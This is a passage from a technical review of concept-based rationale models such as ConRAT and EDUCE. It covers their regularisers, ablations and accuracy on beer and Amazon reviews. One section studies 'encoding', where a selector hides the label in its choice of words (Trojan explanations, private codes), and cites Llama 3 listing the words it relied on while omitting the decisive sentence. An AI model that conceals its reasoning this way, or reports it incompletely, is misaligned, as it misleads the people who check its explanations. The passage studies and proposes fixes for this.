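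This rescaling doesn't change the ratios between the α's. If the same four words landed in the aroma slot instead of the appearance slot, they would count 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 times as much. But these ratios are a limited guide to which concepts matter most in general, because the two slots are supposed to hold different words. The recurrent network can recognise remarks about foam and colour and give them consistently larger values of d, which would make up for a small α. Averaging the size of αₖPₖsₖ over many reviews would be a better guide.

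The sum is also linear only across concepts. Within a snippet, the recurrent network can combine words in arbitrary ways. If "stale hops, but a velvety body" fills one slot, the reader gets one number for the whole phrase and, as with a single rationale, can't tell how much each part contributed. This must happen often with snippets of 20 words. The model also has nothing like the stability penalty of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola to keep Pₖ from changing sharply when one word in a snippet changes.

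### Is each term the sentiment about its aspect?

A reader who sees a contribution of +0.6 next to an aroma snippet will assume that the reviewer liked the aroma. An appendix to the ConRAT paper tests this. Antognini and Faltings matched the concepts by hand to the aspects of beer and compared the sentiment ConRAT assigned to each aspect with the reviewer's own rating of it. They do not spell out how they got the sentiment for an aspect, but presumably they took the label that the matching concept favored. ConRAT had trained only on the overall label. The accuracies, in percent, were:

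| Snippet length | Appearance | Aroma | Palate | Taste | Overall label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 91.75 | 91.85 | 94.37 | 92.35 | 90.44 |
| 10 words | 92.25 | 91.05 | 83.80 | 91.85 | 91.25 |
| 20 words | 67.71 | 74.85 | 77.16 | 80.58 | 91.35 |

Antognini and Faltings call these results competitive with methods trained on each aspect's own ratings. That is fair for the two shorter lengths, but at 20 words ConRAT fell far behind the method of Lei and colleagues, which reached between 87% and 96% on the same four aspects. ConRAT's accuracy on the overall label did not drop.

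The overall label constrains only the sum of the contributions. Contributions of 1.2 and 0.6 give the same output as 2.8 and −1.0, and therefore the same loss on the label. Short snippets may help each contribution match the opinion in its snippet, because five or ten words often contain only one opinion. At 20 words per snippet, ConRAT's ten concepts could cover 200 words, more than the average review has, so the snippets have to overlap or run across several aspects. This explanation is a guess, because the paper does not discuss the drop.

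The good results for short snippets are also hard to interpret. Someone who likes a beer usually likes both its smell and its taste, and Antognini and Faltings attribute the mistakes of rival methods to such correlations. A term that only reflected the overall verdict would therefore agree with the aspect ratings most of the time. Antognini and Faltings do not report how accurate ConRAT's overall prediction would be if it were used as the guess for every aspect. Without that comparison, 92% for aroma is not good evidence that the aroma term measures opinions about aroma.

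### How a choice of snippets can give away the label

Antognini and Faltings write that a concept's mask is "by definition faithful to the model's inner workings". This is true in the sense that the predictor receives no other words. But the generator reads the entire review before it picks the snippets, so its choice can also carry information.

The generator's choice of snippets can carry more than enough information to encode the label. A snippet with 184 possible starting points can carry about 7.5 bits in its position alone, so ten snippets can carry about 75 bits, while a positive or negative label needs only one. For example, a generator could put its snippets near the beginning of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones. ConRAT's masks leave blanks where the other words were, so the predictor could in principle learn to use the snippets' positions. In EDUCE, the generator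 could choose snippets to switch presence scores on or off according to the label, and ten presence scores are more than enough to encode one of four news categories. In both cases the sum would still be correct, but its terms would mean nothing. A related problem in concept bottleneck models, which predict from concepts named in advance, is called leakage.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* gave the example of a selected full stop that stands for "positive". *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that such a code can be the best solution when a selector and a predictor are trained together with a penalty for each feature they use. If the features together fully determine the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution selects at most one feature, because the choice of feature can encode the label. The proof does not apply directly to ConRAT, which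 uses fixed-length snippets and does not reward using fewer words. Still, it shows that accurate predictions from a selection do not guarantee that the selected words matter.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call a rationale of this kind a Trojan explanation. They trained a separate network to predict a model's decisions from its masks alone, without the text. For the method of Lei and colleagues, the network was correct 69% of the time on IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41% of the time on AG News, where chance is 25%.

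As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, these figures show that the masks contain information about the decision, but not that the predictor uses it. Some of that information may be incidental. A mask reveals the document's length, for instance, and different kinds of news stories may differ in length. The same test also gave above-chance results, 54% and 35%, for FRESH, a method that trains its selector and predictor separately and so leaves them much less opportunity to develop a code.

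Their second failure needs no code, and it seems more likely in a model that adds up concepts. They imagine a selector that picks only the word "nice" from a long, mixed review of a book holder. The predictor correctly predicts "positive" from that word, but the selector had already determined the label and picked a word to match. Suppose a beer reviewer praises the foam but complains about a muddy color. The appearance slot can hold only one of these remarks. A generator that has already classified the review as positive can select the remark about the foam, and do the same for aroma, palate and taste. Every term in the sum would then be positive, so the mixed review would look entirely favorable.

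### Measuring what the selection adds

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define this worry precisely in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes the label if knowing which inputs it selected helps predict the label beyond what the values of those inputs reveal. Their example uses three coin flips, a, b and c. With probability 0.9, the label copies a if c is 1 and b if c is 0. The explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c.

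Suppose the explanation shows a = 1. Someone who knows only that a is 1 should give the label 1 a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if c is 1) and 0.5 (if c is 0). Someone who also knows that the explanation chose to show a can work out that c is 1, and should raise the probability to 0.9.

Tests that erase the selected inputs and check what the remaining inputs can still predict also fail on this example. Once the right coin is erased, the remaining inputs are useless for prediction, so the explanation gets a perfect score. Passing the similar test by DeYoung and colleagues would not rule out encoding either.

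Puli and colleagues propose a score with two parts. The first measures how well the selected values predict the label for a reader who does not know why they were selected. The second subtracts a penalty for anything the selection itself adds to that prediction. Guessing between two equally common labels scores −0.69, and with a heavy enough penalty, every explanation that encodes scores lower than that. Both parts are estimated with trained networks, so a poor estimate can flag an explanation that does not encode or miss one that does.

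A test of the score used Llama 3, a language model, and film reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow". A second sentence either confirmed the first or told the reader to swap the adjectives. Llama 3 had to judge the sentiment about the film and list every word it had relied on. For more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective that was. The score was −2.78.

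A sum of concepts has particular difficulty with reviews that include an instruction to swap one adjective for another. If one concept holds the adjective and another holds the instruction, the model can only add their terms, so the instruction cannot reverse the adjective's effect. The model can get the label right only if the generator uses the instruction to select the other adjective. Beer reviews rarely contain such instructions, but they do contain phrases like "I wanted to love this" and "for a cheap lager", which also affect how other words should be read. Adding the concepts makes the last step easy to read, but it may push these interactions back into the choice of snippets, where the reader cannot see them.

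### Models that hide the label without being told to

The clearest demonstration is Holvoet's (2025) master's thesis, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*. It uses FEVER, a collection of factual claims, each paired with a document that supports or refutes it. Judging whether a document supports a claim requires seeing the claim, and a network trained on the documents alone was right only 56% of the time. Holvoet trained models in which a selector picks 10% or 20% of the words and a predictor uses only those, with an extra penalty for picking any word of the claim. The selectors learned to pick no words from the claim, yet the best models still reached 80% and 78% accuracy, respectively. The predictor must have been getting information about the claim from how the selector chose words in the document. For one claim about Papua, the selected words were "papua", "indonesia",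 "indonesian" and "guinea", repeated many times.

This penalty forced the models to cheat, so the result shows only that they can cheat. But some models also cheated without the penalty. In training runs that differed only in their random starting values, the models selected between 2% and 94% of the claim. Some that selected only 2% to 4% had test accuracies of 75% to 77%. Holvoet could not work out what code these models were using.

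Her measure of unfaithfulness compares a model's accuracy with that of a separate network trained on full texts and given the same selected words. For the models that avoided the claim, the separate network's accuracy was 49%, no better than chance. This probably overstates the problem a little, since a network trained only on full texts may do poorly on fragments of any kind. The claim's absence from the selected words is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness. The thesis tested only one architecture, with large pre-trained networks as both selector and predictor, on two datasets.

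*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) also finds that pre-trained networks make meaningless rationales more common. EDUCE and ConRAT use smaller recurrent networks, which may be less likely to produce them. Such networks can still work out the label. ConRAT's teacher, a recurrent network whose outputs ConRAT learns to imitate, read whole beer reviews and classified 91.4% of them correctly.

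Self-explaining networks for graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds, have the same problem. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show that many of these networks can predict as well as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they reach the label. An attacker can plant such explanations to hide the use of a sensitive attribute, but Azzolin and colleagues also found them arising in ordinary training.

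### What can be done about it

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the predictor decides from the full text and the selected words only explain the decision, as in Brinner and Zarrieß's method. The predictor must also reach the same decision from the selected words alone. This change would have a serious drawback for ConRAT, because the sum of concepts would only explain a different model's prediction.

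Holvoet keeps the original order and adds a loss term that penalizes the squared difference between the model's output and that of a fixed network, which was trained on full texts and now receives the same selected words. This makes a private code of little use, because the fixed network has never learned it. Average unfaithfulness fell from 0.21 to 0.08 for models that selected 10% of the words, and from 0.11 to 0.03 for those that selected 20%. Some drop was to be expected, because the loss and the measure rely on the same kind of comparison. But the models also went back to selecting the claim, between 60% and 98% of it in every run, although no part of the new loss refers to the claim. Accuracy stayed about the same.

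ConRAT could adopt this with a small change. Its training already penalizes the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, but the teacher's input is the whole review. The penalty therefore rewards ConRAT for matching the full-text prediction by any means, including a code. If the teacher were given the snippets instead, the penalty would favor snippets that an outsider can understand.

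Neither EDUCE nor ConRAT has been tested in any of these ways, so there is no direct evidence that either one hides labels in its selections. However, an experiment in the EDUCE paper gives some reason for concern. Bouchacourt and Denoyer trained a version without the penalty that keeps concepts distinct, and its presence scores predicted the correct label for 97.4% of the DBpedia entries, slightly more than the full model's 97.0%. Yet a classifier trained afterwards on its snippets identified the right concept, out of ten, only 26% of the time.

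Crowd workers who saw only a snippet guessed its aspect and sentiment correctly more often with ConRAT than with its rivals, which is mild evidence that the snippets are not mostly a code. But the generator could still be selecting real praise to fit a prediction it has already made. One could test for this by taking reviews with mixed opinions about a single aspect and checking whether ConRAT's choice between the praise and the complaint follows the overall label.

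## What keeps the concepts distinct and readable?

A model can predict the label well without having distinct concepts. If a reviewer writes "this is an absolutely fantastic beer", ConRAT could take all five of its snippets from that sentence and get the label right. All five terms in the sum would then be based on the same evidence, and none would be about appearance or aroma. EDUCE and ConRAT therefore add regularisers to the label loss. ConRAT's two regularisers compare the snippets within one review, while EDUCE's single regulariser compares snippets across the whole collection.

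### Counting shared words

ConRAT's overlap penalty is

‖MMᵀ − ℓI‖²_F

M is the table of masks, with one row per concept and one column per word, and Mᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The squared Frobenius norm, ‖·‖²_F, is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries.

The entry of MMᵀ in row i and column j is the sum of the word-by-word products of masks i and j. A product is 1 only where both masks have a 1, so the entry is the number of words that snippets i and j share. Each diagonal entry multiplies a mask by itself, which gives the snippet's length. Subtracting ℓI therefore leaves zero on the diagonal for any snippet of full length ℓ.

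In the invented review of the hazy gold beer, the three snippets of four words do not overlap, so the penalty is zero. Suppose the aroma snippet had started two words earlier and read "white foam smells of". It would share two words with "gold with white foam", and MMᵀ − ℓI would be

| | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Aroma | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Palate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

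The penalty is 2² + 2² = 8, since each pair of concepts has two entries in the table.

With ten-word snippets, two that share four words add 2 × 4² = 32 to the penalty, and two identical ones add 2 × 10² = 200. Squaring penalizes one large overlap more than many small ones with the same total, so ten pairs that share one word each add only 20. The diagonal matters only at the end of a document. A snippet that starts at the third-last word has room for three words instead of ten, which adds (3 − 10)² = 49. ConRAT can easily avoid this by starting the snippet seven words earlier.

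Antognini and Faltings multiply the overlap penalty by 0.05. If their code follows the printed formula, two snippets that share four words add 1.6 to the loss, more than twice the loss from a coin-flip guess at the label (0.69). But the gradient for a pair is proportional to the number of words they share, so the penalty has no effect once the snippets stop overlapping, even if they are neighbors that describe the same aroma.

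*A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2017) used a predecessor of this formula, ‖AAᵀ − I‖²_F, to stop several rows of attention weights from focusing on the same words. The weights in each row of A add up to 1, so the row's diagonal entry in AAᵀ, which is the sum of their squares, reaches 1 only if a single word has all the weight. A row spread evenly over ten words has a diagonal entry of 0.1 and adds 0.81 to the penalty, so the penalty also encourages each row to concentrate on a few words. ConRAT doesn't need this second effect because its masks have a fixed length.

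### Comparing what the snippets contain

Two snippets can have no words in common and still repeat each other. ConRAT's second regulariser, the diversity penalty, therefore compares their content. It is the average, over all pairs of concepts, of

cos(Hᵢ, Hⱼ)

where Hᵢ is the list of numbers with which ConRAT's selector represents snippet i. The cosine is 1 if two such vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

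The lowest possible average is not zero. To find it, scale every vector to length 1 and call the results u₁ to u_K. The squared length of their sum is

‖u₁ + u₂ + … + u_K‖² = K + (sum of the cosines over all ordered pairs)

because each vector multiplied by itself gives 1, and there are K of them. A squared length cannot be negative, so the cosines must add up to at least −K. There are K(K − 1) ordered pairs, so the average is at least

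−K / (K(K − 1)) = −1/(K − 1)

This is −0.25 for five concepts and about −0.11 for ten. The penalty therefore keeps falling as ConRAT pushes snippets further apart, even after they are unrelated (a cosine of zero).

The average cosine reaches its minimum whenever the concept vectors sum to zero, which can happen even if some of them are identical. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning with Hyperspherical Uniformity* that, for the units of a neural network, this condition is necessary but not sufficient for spreading vectors evenly, since vectors can also cancel in opposite pairs. With four concepts, for example, two vectors could point one way and two the opposite way. Two of the six cosines would then be 1 and four would be −1. Their average would be −1/3, the same as for four evenly spread vectors, even though the model would have only two different concepts.

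An odd number of concepts cannot all be paired off, but some can still be duplicates. With five, two can coincide while the other three balance them. Squaring the cosines before averaging would have prevented this, because positive and negative cosines could then no longer cancel. The label loss may well keep ConRAT from such solutions in practice, but the paper does not report the cosines after training.

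### What each part is for

Antognini and Faltings designed these terms around the three requirements of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola: fidelity, diversity and grounding. They credit both penalties with diversity. Fidelity, or preserving the relevant information, comes from the label loss and the diversity penalty. Grounding comes from the fixed snippet length, since a person can read ten consecutive words.

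The assignment to diversity is the most convincing. The paper does not explain how a low cosine preserves relevant information, but presumably snippets with different content cover more of what the reviewer wrote. A snippet can also differ from the others by being irrelevant, so relevance has to depend mostly on the label loss, and Antognini and Faltings concede that this loss does not stop ConRAT from using accidental correlations. The case for grounding is weaker still, because a reader can understand each snippet in a slot without knowing what the snippets have in common.

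Neither penalty depends on the presence scores. If only present concepts counted, ConRAT could avoid both penalties by marking all but one concept as absent, which would make it an ordinary rationale model with one snippet. The drawback is that the snippet chosen for palate must be distinct from the others even when the review never mentions palate.

### Guessing the concept from the snippet

EDUCE trains an additional network, the concept classifier, to predict which concept a snippet belongs to, instead of penalizing shared words. This needs no human labels, because each snippet's label is the concept EDUCE picked it for.

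The classifier takes the average word vector s of a snippet and computes a score θ_c · s for each concept c, where θ_c is a vector of learned weights. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct concept. If "creamy tan head" comes from concept 7 and the classifier gives concept 7 a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If EDUCE picks "creamy tan head" equally often for concepts 7 and 2, the best the classifier can do is give each a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69 in both cases.

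EDUCE adds this loss, weighted by λ, to the label loss and trains all parts of the model together. The classifier learns to recognize the concepts, while the rest of the model learns to choose snippets it can classify easily. Because the same classifier handles all documents, the loss favors using each concept consistently across them. If concept 7 covers remarks about foam in most reviews, using concept 2 for foam in a single review raises the loss.

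The loss counts only the snippets of concepts that EDUCE marks as present, so EDUCE can also lower the loss by marking fewer concepts. Bouchacourt and Denoyer therefore compared it with a version that replaces the concept classifier with an L1 penalty of a fixed amount for each concept present. They also tested a version with neither the classifier nor the penalty, and a recurrent network that reads the full text and has no concepts.

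The distinctness of the concepts was measured by how often a new classifier could name the right concept for a snippet. The snippets of all concepts present in the test documents were split into two sets, one to train the classifier and one to test it. These are the results with ten concepts, averaged over five training runs. The last two columns for each collection give the new classifier's accuracy and the average number of concepts present in a document.

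| Model | AG News: label | Concept | Present | DBpedia: label | Concept | Present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 92.1% | – | – | 98.8% | – | – |
| No concept loss | 88.2% | 31% | 5.2 | 97.4% | 26% | 5.5 |
| L1 penalty, weight 0.1 | 86.3% | 56% | 2.2 | 96.5% | 44% | 3.1 |
| L1 penalty, weight 1 | 53% | 89% | 0.5 | 84% | 77% | 1.3 |
| EDUCE, λ = 0.1 | 87.5% | 78% | 2.4 | 97.0% | 82% | 3.5 |

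On AG News, the concept loss raises concept accuracy from 31% to 78% and lowers label accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Most of EDUCE's disadvantage against the full-text network comes from predicting with ten binary values, which reduces label accuracy by 3.9 points before any concept loss is added. The weight on the concept loss, λ, has to be fairly large, since concept accuracy on AG News was only 40% at λ = 0.01.

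The comparison with the L1 penalty shows that marking fewer concepts does not fully explain the improvement. With the smaller weight, the L1 version has slightly fewer concepts present than EDUCE on both collections, yet its concepts are much harder to tell apart. With the larger weight, it reaches 89% concept accuracy on AG News by marking very few concepts, an average of 0.5 per story. At least half of the stories therefore have none, and for those the model can only guess.

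EDUCE's 78% has a standard error of 6.5 points across five runs, so the concepts must have been much easier to tell apart in some runs than in others. The test is also close to the training objective, since EDUCE is trained to pick snippets that a classifier can sort by concept, and the test measures how well another classifier sorts them.

### Separable concepts with little meaning

DBpedia shows how far apart "a classifier can sort the snippets" and "a person can understand the concept" may be. One of its entries is about Transurban, an Australian toll road company, and includes the phrase "it is a top 50 company on the australian securities exchange". Four of EDUCE's ten concepts take their snippets from these few words:

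| Concept | From the Transurban entry | From other entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a top 50 company | a secondary school; a house at |
| 3 | top 50 company | endemic australian genus; bollywood film released |
| 5 | is a top 50 company | is a genus of crane fly; is a village |
| 6 | company on the | bird of prey in; school for grades |

Concept 5 seems to mean "starts with 'is a'", and concept 0 "starts with 'a' but not 'is'". Snippets in concept 6 end in a preposition or a similar word. These patterns shift the average word vector enough for a linear classifier to detect them, which is how this model can score 82%. But a person learns almost nothing from seeing that an entry contains both concepts 0 and 5, since entries about companies, villages and flies all do.

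The number of concepts may be part of the reason. With ten concepts for fourteen categories, EDUCE can't give each category its own. It has to identify most categories by which combination of concepts is present, and the loss doesn't require each concept in a combination to mean anything on its own. Such combinations are close to the private codes that can develop between a generator and a predictor.

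ConRAT's overlap penalty would discourage two concepts from selecting nearly the same words. "A top 50 company" and "is a top 50 company" share four words, so a model with that penalty would be pushed to select a different snippet for one of them. EDUCE has no such penalty, but its concept classifier discourages concepts from changing meaning between documents, a safeguard that ConRAT lacks.

The AG News concepts are better. Bouchacourt and Denoyer interpret five of the ten as computing, corporations and oil, finance, sports events, and government, and say a sixth is less clear. The snippets support this fairly well. One concept includes "oil prices and" and "oil giant sibneft", and another includes "olympic 100-meter freestyle" and "athletes were already". But two of the remaining concepts mostly contain the places and news agencies that open a story, such as "london ( reuters" and "new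 york -". These snippets are consistent and easy to recognize. They may even help predict the label, since some agencies may cover more business news than others, but they do not explain what makes a story a business story.

Similarly, when EDUCE learned to predict only the palate rating from beer reviews, some training runs produced a concept for numbers, with snippets like "12 ounce bottle". A concept classifier would easily recognize these snippets.

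### The same concept in every review

ConRAT computes both of its penalties separately for each document. Suppose slot 1 holds the appearance snippet and slot 2 the aroma snippet in one review, and the other way around in the next. The swap changes neither the overlap penalty nor the cosine penalty, because exchanging two rows does not change a sum over all pairs. The concepts could therefore switch slots in every review without increasing either penalty.

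The model uses the same learned weights for every review, which discourages shuffling. The generator scores the possible start positions for concept 1 with the same function each time, and the selector evaluates concept 1 with the same list of weights. If these weights give high scores to words like "foam" and "head" in one review, they will do so in other reviews too. A shuffled model would need to learn when to switch concepts, and would gain little from doing so.

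This gives some kind of consistency, but not necessarily consistency of meaning. The generator is a recurrent network, so it can also respond to a word's position in the review. The sample reviews in the ConRAT paper usually discuss appearance first, then smell and taste, and some label the parts "a:", "s:", "t:" and so on. A slot that learned to select the text after "a:" would look like an appearance concept even if it hadn't learned to recognize descriptions of foam or color. That would work on BeerAdvocate, but probably not on reviews without such a fixed order.

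A later model adds an explicit penalty for inconsistency. Zhang, Gao and Ma (2022), in *Learning to Select Prototypical Parts for Interpretable Sequential Data Modeling*, describe a classifier for text, heart signals and proteins that also selects several parts of the input and adds up their weighted representations. Its parts need not be consecutive words. For each concept, its stability penalty takes every pair of inputs in a training batch and adds

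1 − cos(cᵢ, cⱼ)

where cᵢ and cⱼ represent the parts selected for that concept in inputs i and j. If a slot holds foam in one review and aroma in the next, the cosine should be low and the penalty high. EDUCE's classifier achieves something similar by asking which concept a snippet belongs to, and contrastive training would do both at once, pulling snippets of the same concept together and pushing others apart.

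Zhang and colleagues use a much weaker penalty than ConRAT to keep concepts apart within an input. As printed, it is max(0, 2 − d), where d is the number of elements on which two masks disagree. The masks for "a top 50 company" and "top 50 company on" disagree only on "a" and "on", so the penalty would be zero. ConRAT's penalty would be 18 for the three shared words. Zhang and colleagues also found that some slots occasionally selected the entire input while the others selected nothing, so they added a third penalty on the share of elements selected.

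Researchers studying large language models have recently run into the same problem. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many units, ideally with one recognizable concept per unit. Training usually keeps the units' total activity low for each piece of text separately. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *C²R* that this lets a single concept split across several units. In one kind of failure, a unit for words that start with S doesn't activate on "short" and "small" because more specific units respond to those words instead.

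A penalty that adds up activity text by text does not discourage splitting one concept between two units. Suppose a concept appears with strength 3 in one text and 4 in another. The penalty is 3 + 4 = 7 whether one unit represents the concept in both texts or two units represent it in one text each. Jin and colleagues instead calculate a length for each unit across the whole batch and add up the lengths. This gives √(3² + 4²) = 5 for the single unit and 3 + 4 = 7 for the two separate units, so training tends to keep the concept in one unit. They apply this penalty only to units that point in similar directions, since otherwise it would also merge unrelated concepts.

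These units are numbers inside a language model, not snippets, so their experiments don't show that ConRAT's concepts scatter. But the argument applies to any penalty that a model computes one document at a time, which includes all of ConRAT's penalties.

### Removing one part at a time

Antognini and Faltings tested how much each part of ConRAT contributes by training the model without it. They used five concepts of ten words on beer reviews, without pruning.

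| Version | Label accuracy | Precision | Recall | Rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ConRAT | 89.64% | 0.476 | 0.192 | 0.269 |
| Without overlap penalty | 91.05% | 0.315 | 0.132 | 0.184 |
| Without diversity penalty | 90.85% | 0.345 | 0.117 | 0.170 |
| All presence scores fixed at 1 | 89.74% | 0.431 | 0.150 | 0.214 |
| Without teacher | 86.52% | 0.453 | 0.197 | 0.270 |

The concepts depend heavily on both penalties. Without either of them, rationale F1 falls by about a third, a larger drop than when the presence scores have no effect. Antognini and Faltings matched each concept to one aspect for the whole collection, so a slot that picked out aroma in one review and taste in the next would score badly. The full model's slots must therefore be at least partly consistent across reviews, even though neither penalty enforces this.

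The two penalties have similar effects, which is a little surprising given their sizes. With five concepts and a weight of 0.05, the diversity penalty can change the loss by at most 0.06, while the overlap penalty can add several points for a single pair of overlapping snippets. But the overlap penalty stops acting once the snippets are apart, while the diversity penalty acts throughout training.

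Label accuracy rises by 1.4 percentage points without the overlap penalty and by 1.2 without the diversity penalty. In the paper, Antognini and Faltings call this "certainly caused by spurious correlation" with the label. Antognini changed "certainly" to "possibly" in his thesis, and the more cautious wording is right because there is a simpler explanation. Without one of these penalties, the model can put several snippets on the most telling sentence, which is often the reviewer's closing verdict. That sentence is good evidence for the overall label, so accuracy would rise, but the snippets would miss most of the other aspects, so rationale F1 would fall. F1 scores for each aspect could show which explanation is correct, but the paper gives only the average for these versions. It also doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, and that variation could account for some of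 a difference this small.

Antognini and Faltings chose the strength of the penalties from seven values between 0.01 and 1, tuning their models for label accuracy. If the penalties lower accuracy, this procedure favors weak ones, and it selected the second-lowest value for both. Stronger penalties might have made the concepts more readable with only slightly lower accuracy. By contrast, Bouchacourt and Denoyer decided when to stop training EDUCE based on label accuracy plus λ times concept accuracy.

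### The teacher

ConRAT also learns to imitate its teacher, the recurrent network that reads whole reviews. This technique, called knowledge distillation, adds

0.5 × (teacher's output − ConRAT's output)²

to the loss. The teacher's output contains more information than the label does. A lukewarm review and an enthusiastic one can both have the label "positive", but the teacher might give the first a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.99. If ConRAT gives the lukewarm review 0.95, the label loss still pushes it higher, while the teacher's term pulls it back toward 0.7.

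The teacher raises label accuracy from 86.5% to 89.6% but does not improve the concepts, as rationale F1 is 0.270 without it and 0.269 with it. Antognini and Faltings credit the teacher with helping the concepts meet the grounding requirement, but their figures do not support this. They are right that ConRAT beats its rivals on the overall label without the teacher, since the best rival reached 84.4% at the same snippet length.

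### Dropping the concepts that overlap

The overlap penalty can't always reach zero, because an average beer review is too short for ten separate 20-word snippets. Antognini and Faltings deal with the remaining overlap by pruning after training. To find the concepts that overlap least, they calculate the average share of words that overlap between each pair of concepts in the validation reviews.

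Pruning seems to help when the model trains with more concepts than it needs. Antognini and Faltings tested it on Amazon electronics reviews that list both "pros:" and "cons:", treating the first 50 words after each heading as the words a good rationale should contain. They wanted one concept for the side that agrees with the label and one for the opposing side. A model with just two concepts reached a rationale F1 of 0.246 for the agreeing side and 0.065 for the opposing side. A model that trained with six concepts and kept the two that overlapped least reached 0.366 and 0.236. Part of this improvement may come from training with more concepts rather than from pruning, since the experiment changed both at once.

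Low overlap is also a crude criterion for keeping a concept. A slot that always picked "12 ounce bottle" would be kept because it rarely overlapped with any other, while two good concepts for aroma and taste might be dropped because reviewers often discuss both in the same sentence. Pruning also removes terms from the sum after training has fitted the weights to all of them. On beer reviews, the pruned model was still almost as accurate as the teacher.

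## Do the learned concepts match the ones people would name?

People asked to name the themes of beer reviews would probably give a list much like BeerAdvocate's own: appearance, aroma, palate, taste and overall impression. Antognini and Faltings tested whether ConRAT's concepts match these five aspects when the model learns from the overall label alone, and found that they do to some extent. With 20-word snippets, ConRAT's concepts match the aspects better than the rationales of every other model tested, but only half the words in its snippets come from sentences about the right aspect. With shorter snippets, most of its advantage over the other models disappears.

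### Two collections of reviews

The beer experiment uses 60,000 BeerAdvocate reviews, half positive and half negative, with 50,000 for training and 5,000 each for tuning and testing. Antognini and Faltings compared snippets with human judgment on the 994 reviews in which annotators had labeled sentences by aspect. Unlike Lei and colleagues, they did not select reviews whose aspect ratings were less correlated than usual. This makes the task harder but closer to what a classifier would face in practice.

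The other collection contains 24,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, averaging 224 words each. Half have four stars or more and half have two or fewer. In 471 of them, the words after "pros:" and "cons:" stand in for words marked by people, so this test measures whether a model can find the praise and criticism. It can't show whether a concept corresponds to something like battery life or screen quality.

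### The rival models

Antognini and Faltings compared ConRAT with five rationale models:

- **RNP** is the method of Lei and colleagues, with one generator and one predictor.
- **RNP-3P** adds a third network that predicts the label from the unselected words, and the generator learns to leave it as little evidence as possible.
- **Intro-3P** is RNP-3P with a generator that also receives a teacher's predicted label.
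- **InvRAT** is the method of Chang and colleagues, which tries to rule out words that go with the label only by accident.
- **CAR** selects one rationale that supports the label and another that opposes it.

All five select unbroken blocks of words of the same fixed length as ConRAT's snippets and use the same kind of recurrent network. Only the Amazon experiment included CAR.

On beer reviews, Antognini and Faltings trained each of the other four baselines five times, once per aspect, using the star rating for that aspect as the label. They trained ConRAT once, on the overall label. They also tuned the baselines more, trying 16 settings for each aspect, compared with 16 in total for ConRAT.

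The aspect ratings may have helped the rival methods less than one would expect, because the ratings are correlated. A model trained on aroma ratings can therefore do well by selecting praise for the taste. In one review of a Scottish ale, RNP selected the same words for aroma and palate, and InvRAT selected the wrong passages for palate and taste.

ConRAT also has the advantage of choosing all its snippets together, with penalties that push them apart, while the rivals' five separately trained models can all select the same sentence. Antognini and Faltings did not test the rivals with a similar penalty, so it is unclear how much of ConRAT's lead comes from this advantage.

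### Results on beer reviews

Among the competing methods, InvRAT had the highest average rationale F1 at every snippet length. ConRAT trained with ten concepts and kept the five that overlapped least.

| Snippet length | Model | Appearance | Aroma | Palate | Taste | Overall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | ConRAT | 0.553 | 0.336 | 0.323 | 0.424 | 0.607 | 0.449 |
| 20 words | InvRAT | 0.496 | 0.269 | 0.241 | 0.345 | 0.392 | 0.348 |
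| 10 words | ConRAT | 0.348 | 0.227 | 0.173 | 0.203 | 0.449 | 0.280 |
| 10 words | InvRAT | 0.363 | 0.208 | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.407 | 0.255 |
| 5 words | ConRAT | 0.196 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.108 | 0.322 | 0.175 |
| 5 words | InvRAT | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.172 | 0.096 | 0.244 | 0.181 |

At 20 words, ConRAT beats every other model compared on every aspect. At ten words, it leads only on taste and overall. InvRAT beats it on appearance, and RNP beats it on aroma (0.240) and palate (0.206). At five words, ConRAT again leads only on taste and overall, and its average is slightly below InvRAT's.

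A good part of ConRAT's lead comes from the overall aspect, where the reviewer sums up. This is also the only aspect for which ConRAT and its rivals learned from the same label. Without it, ConRAT averages 0.409 against InvRAT's 0.338 at 20 words, 0.238 against 0.218 at ten, and 0.139 against 0.165 at five.

The scores fall as snippets get shorter, partly because a short snippet can't cover a long passage. According to *Breaking Free from MMI*, people marked about 10% to 20% of the words for an aspect, or 18 to 37 words in a beer review of average length. Even a perfect five-word snippet would then have an F1 of only 0.24 to 0.43.

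Precision doesn't have this limit. ConRAT's average precision is 50% with 20-word snippets, 48% with ten words and 47% with five, compared with 42%, 47% and 46% for InvRAT. Words picked at random would have a precision of about 10% to 20%. With 20-word snippets, ConRAT is far above that range on the appearance (58%) and overall (75%) aspects, but closer to it on aroma (32%) and palate (29%).

ConRAT also had a teacher on beer reviews, but this is unlikely to explain its F1 scores, since the version without a teacher scored almost the same. The regular layout of many beer reviews is a more serious concern. Where each aspect has its own heading, a rule that takes the first 20 words after each heading might score quite well, as might one that takes 20 words from each fifth of the text. Antognini and Faltings report no such baseline. The Amazon reviews also have headings, so neither collection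 shows how ConRAT would do on text without a regular layout.

### Five concepts for five aspects

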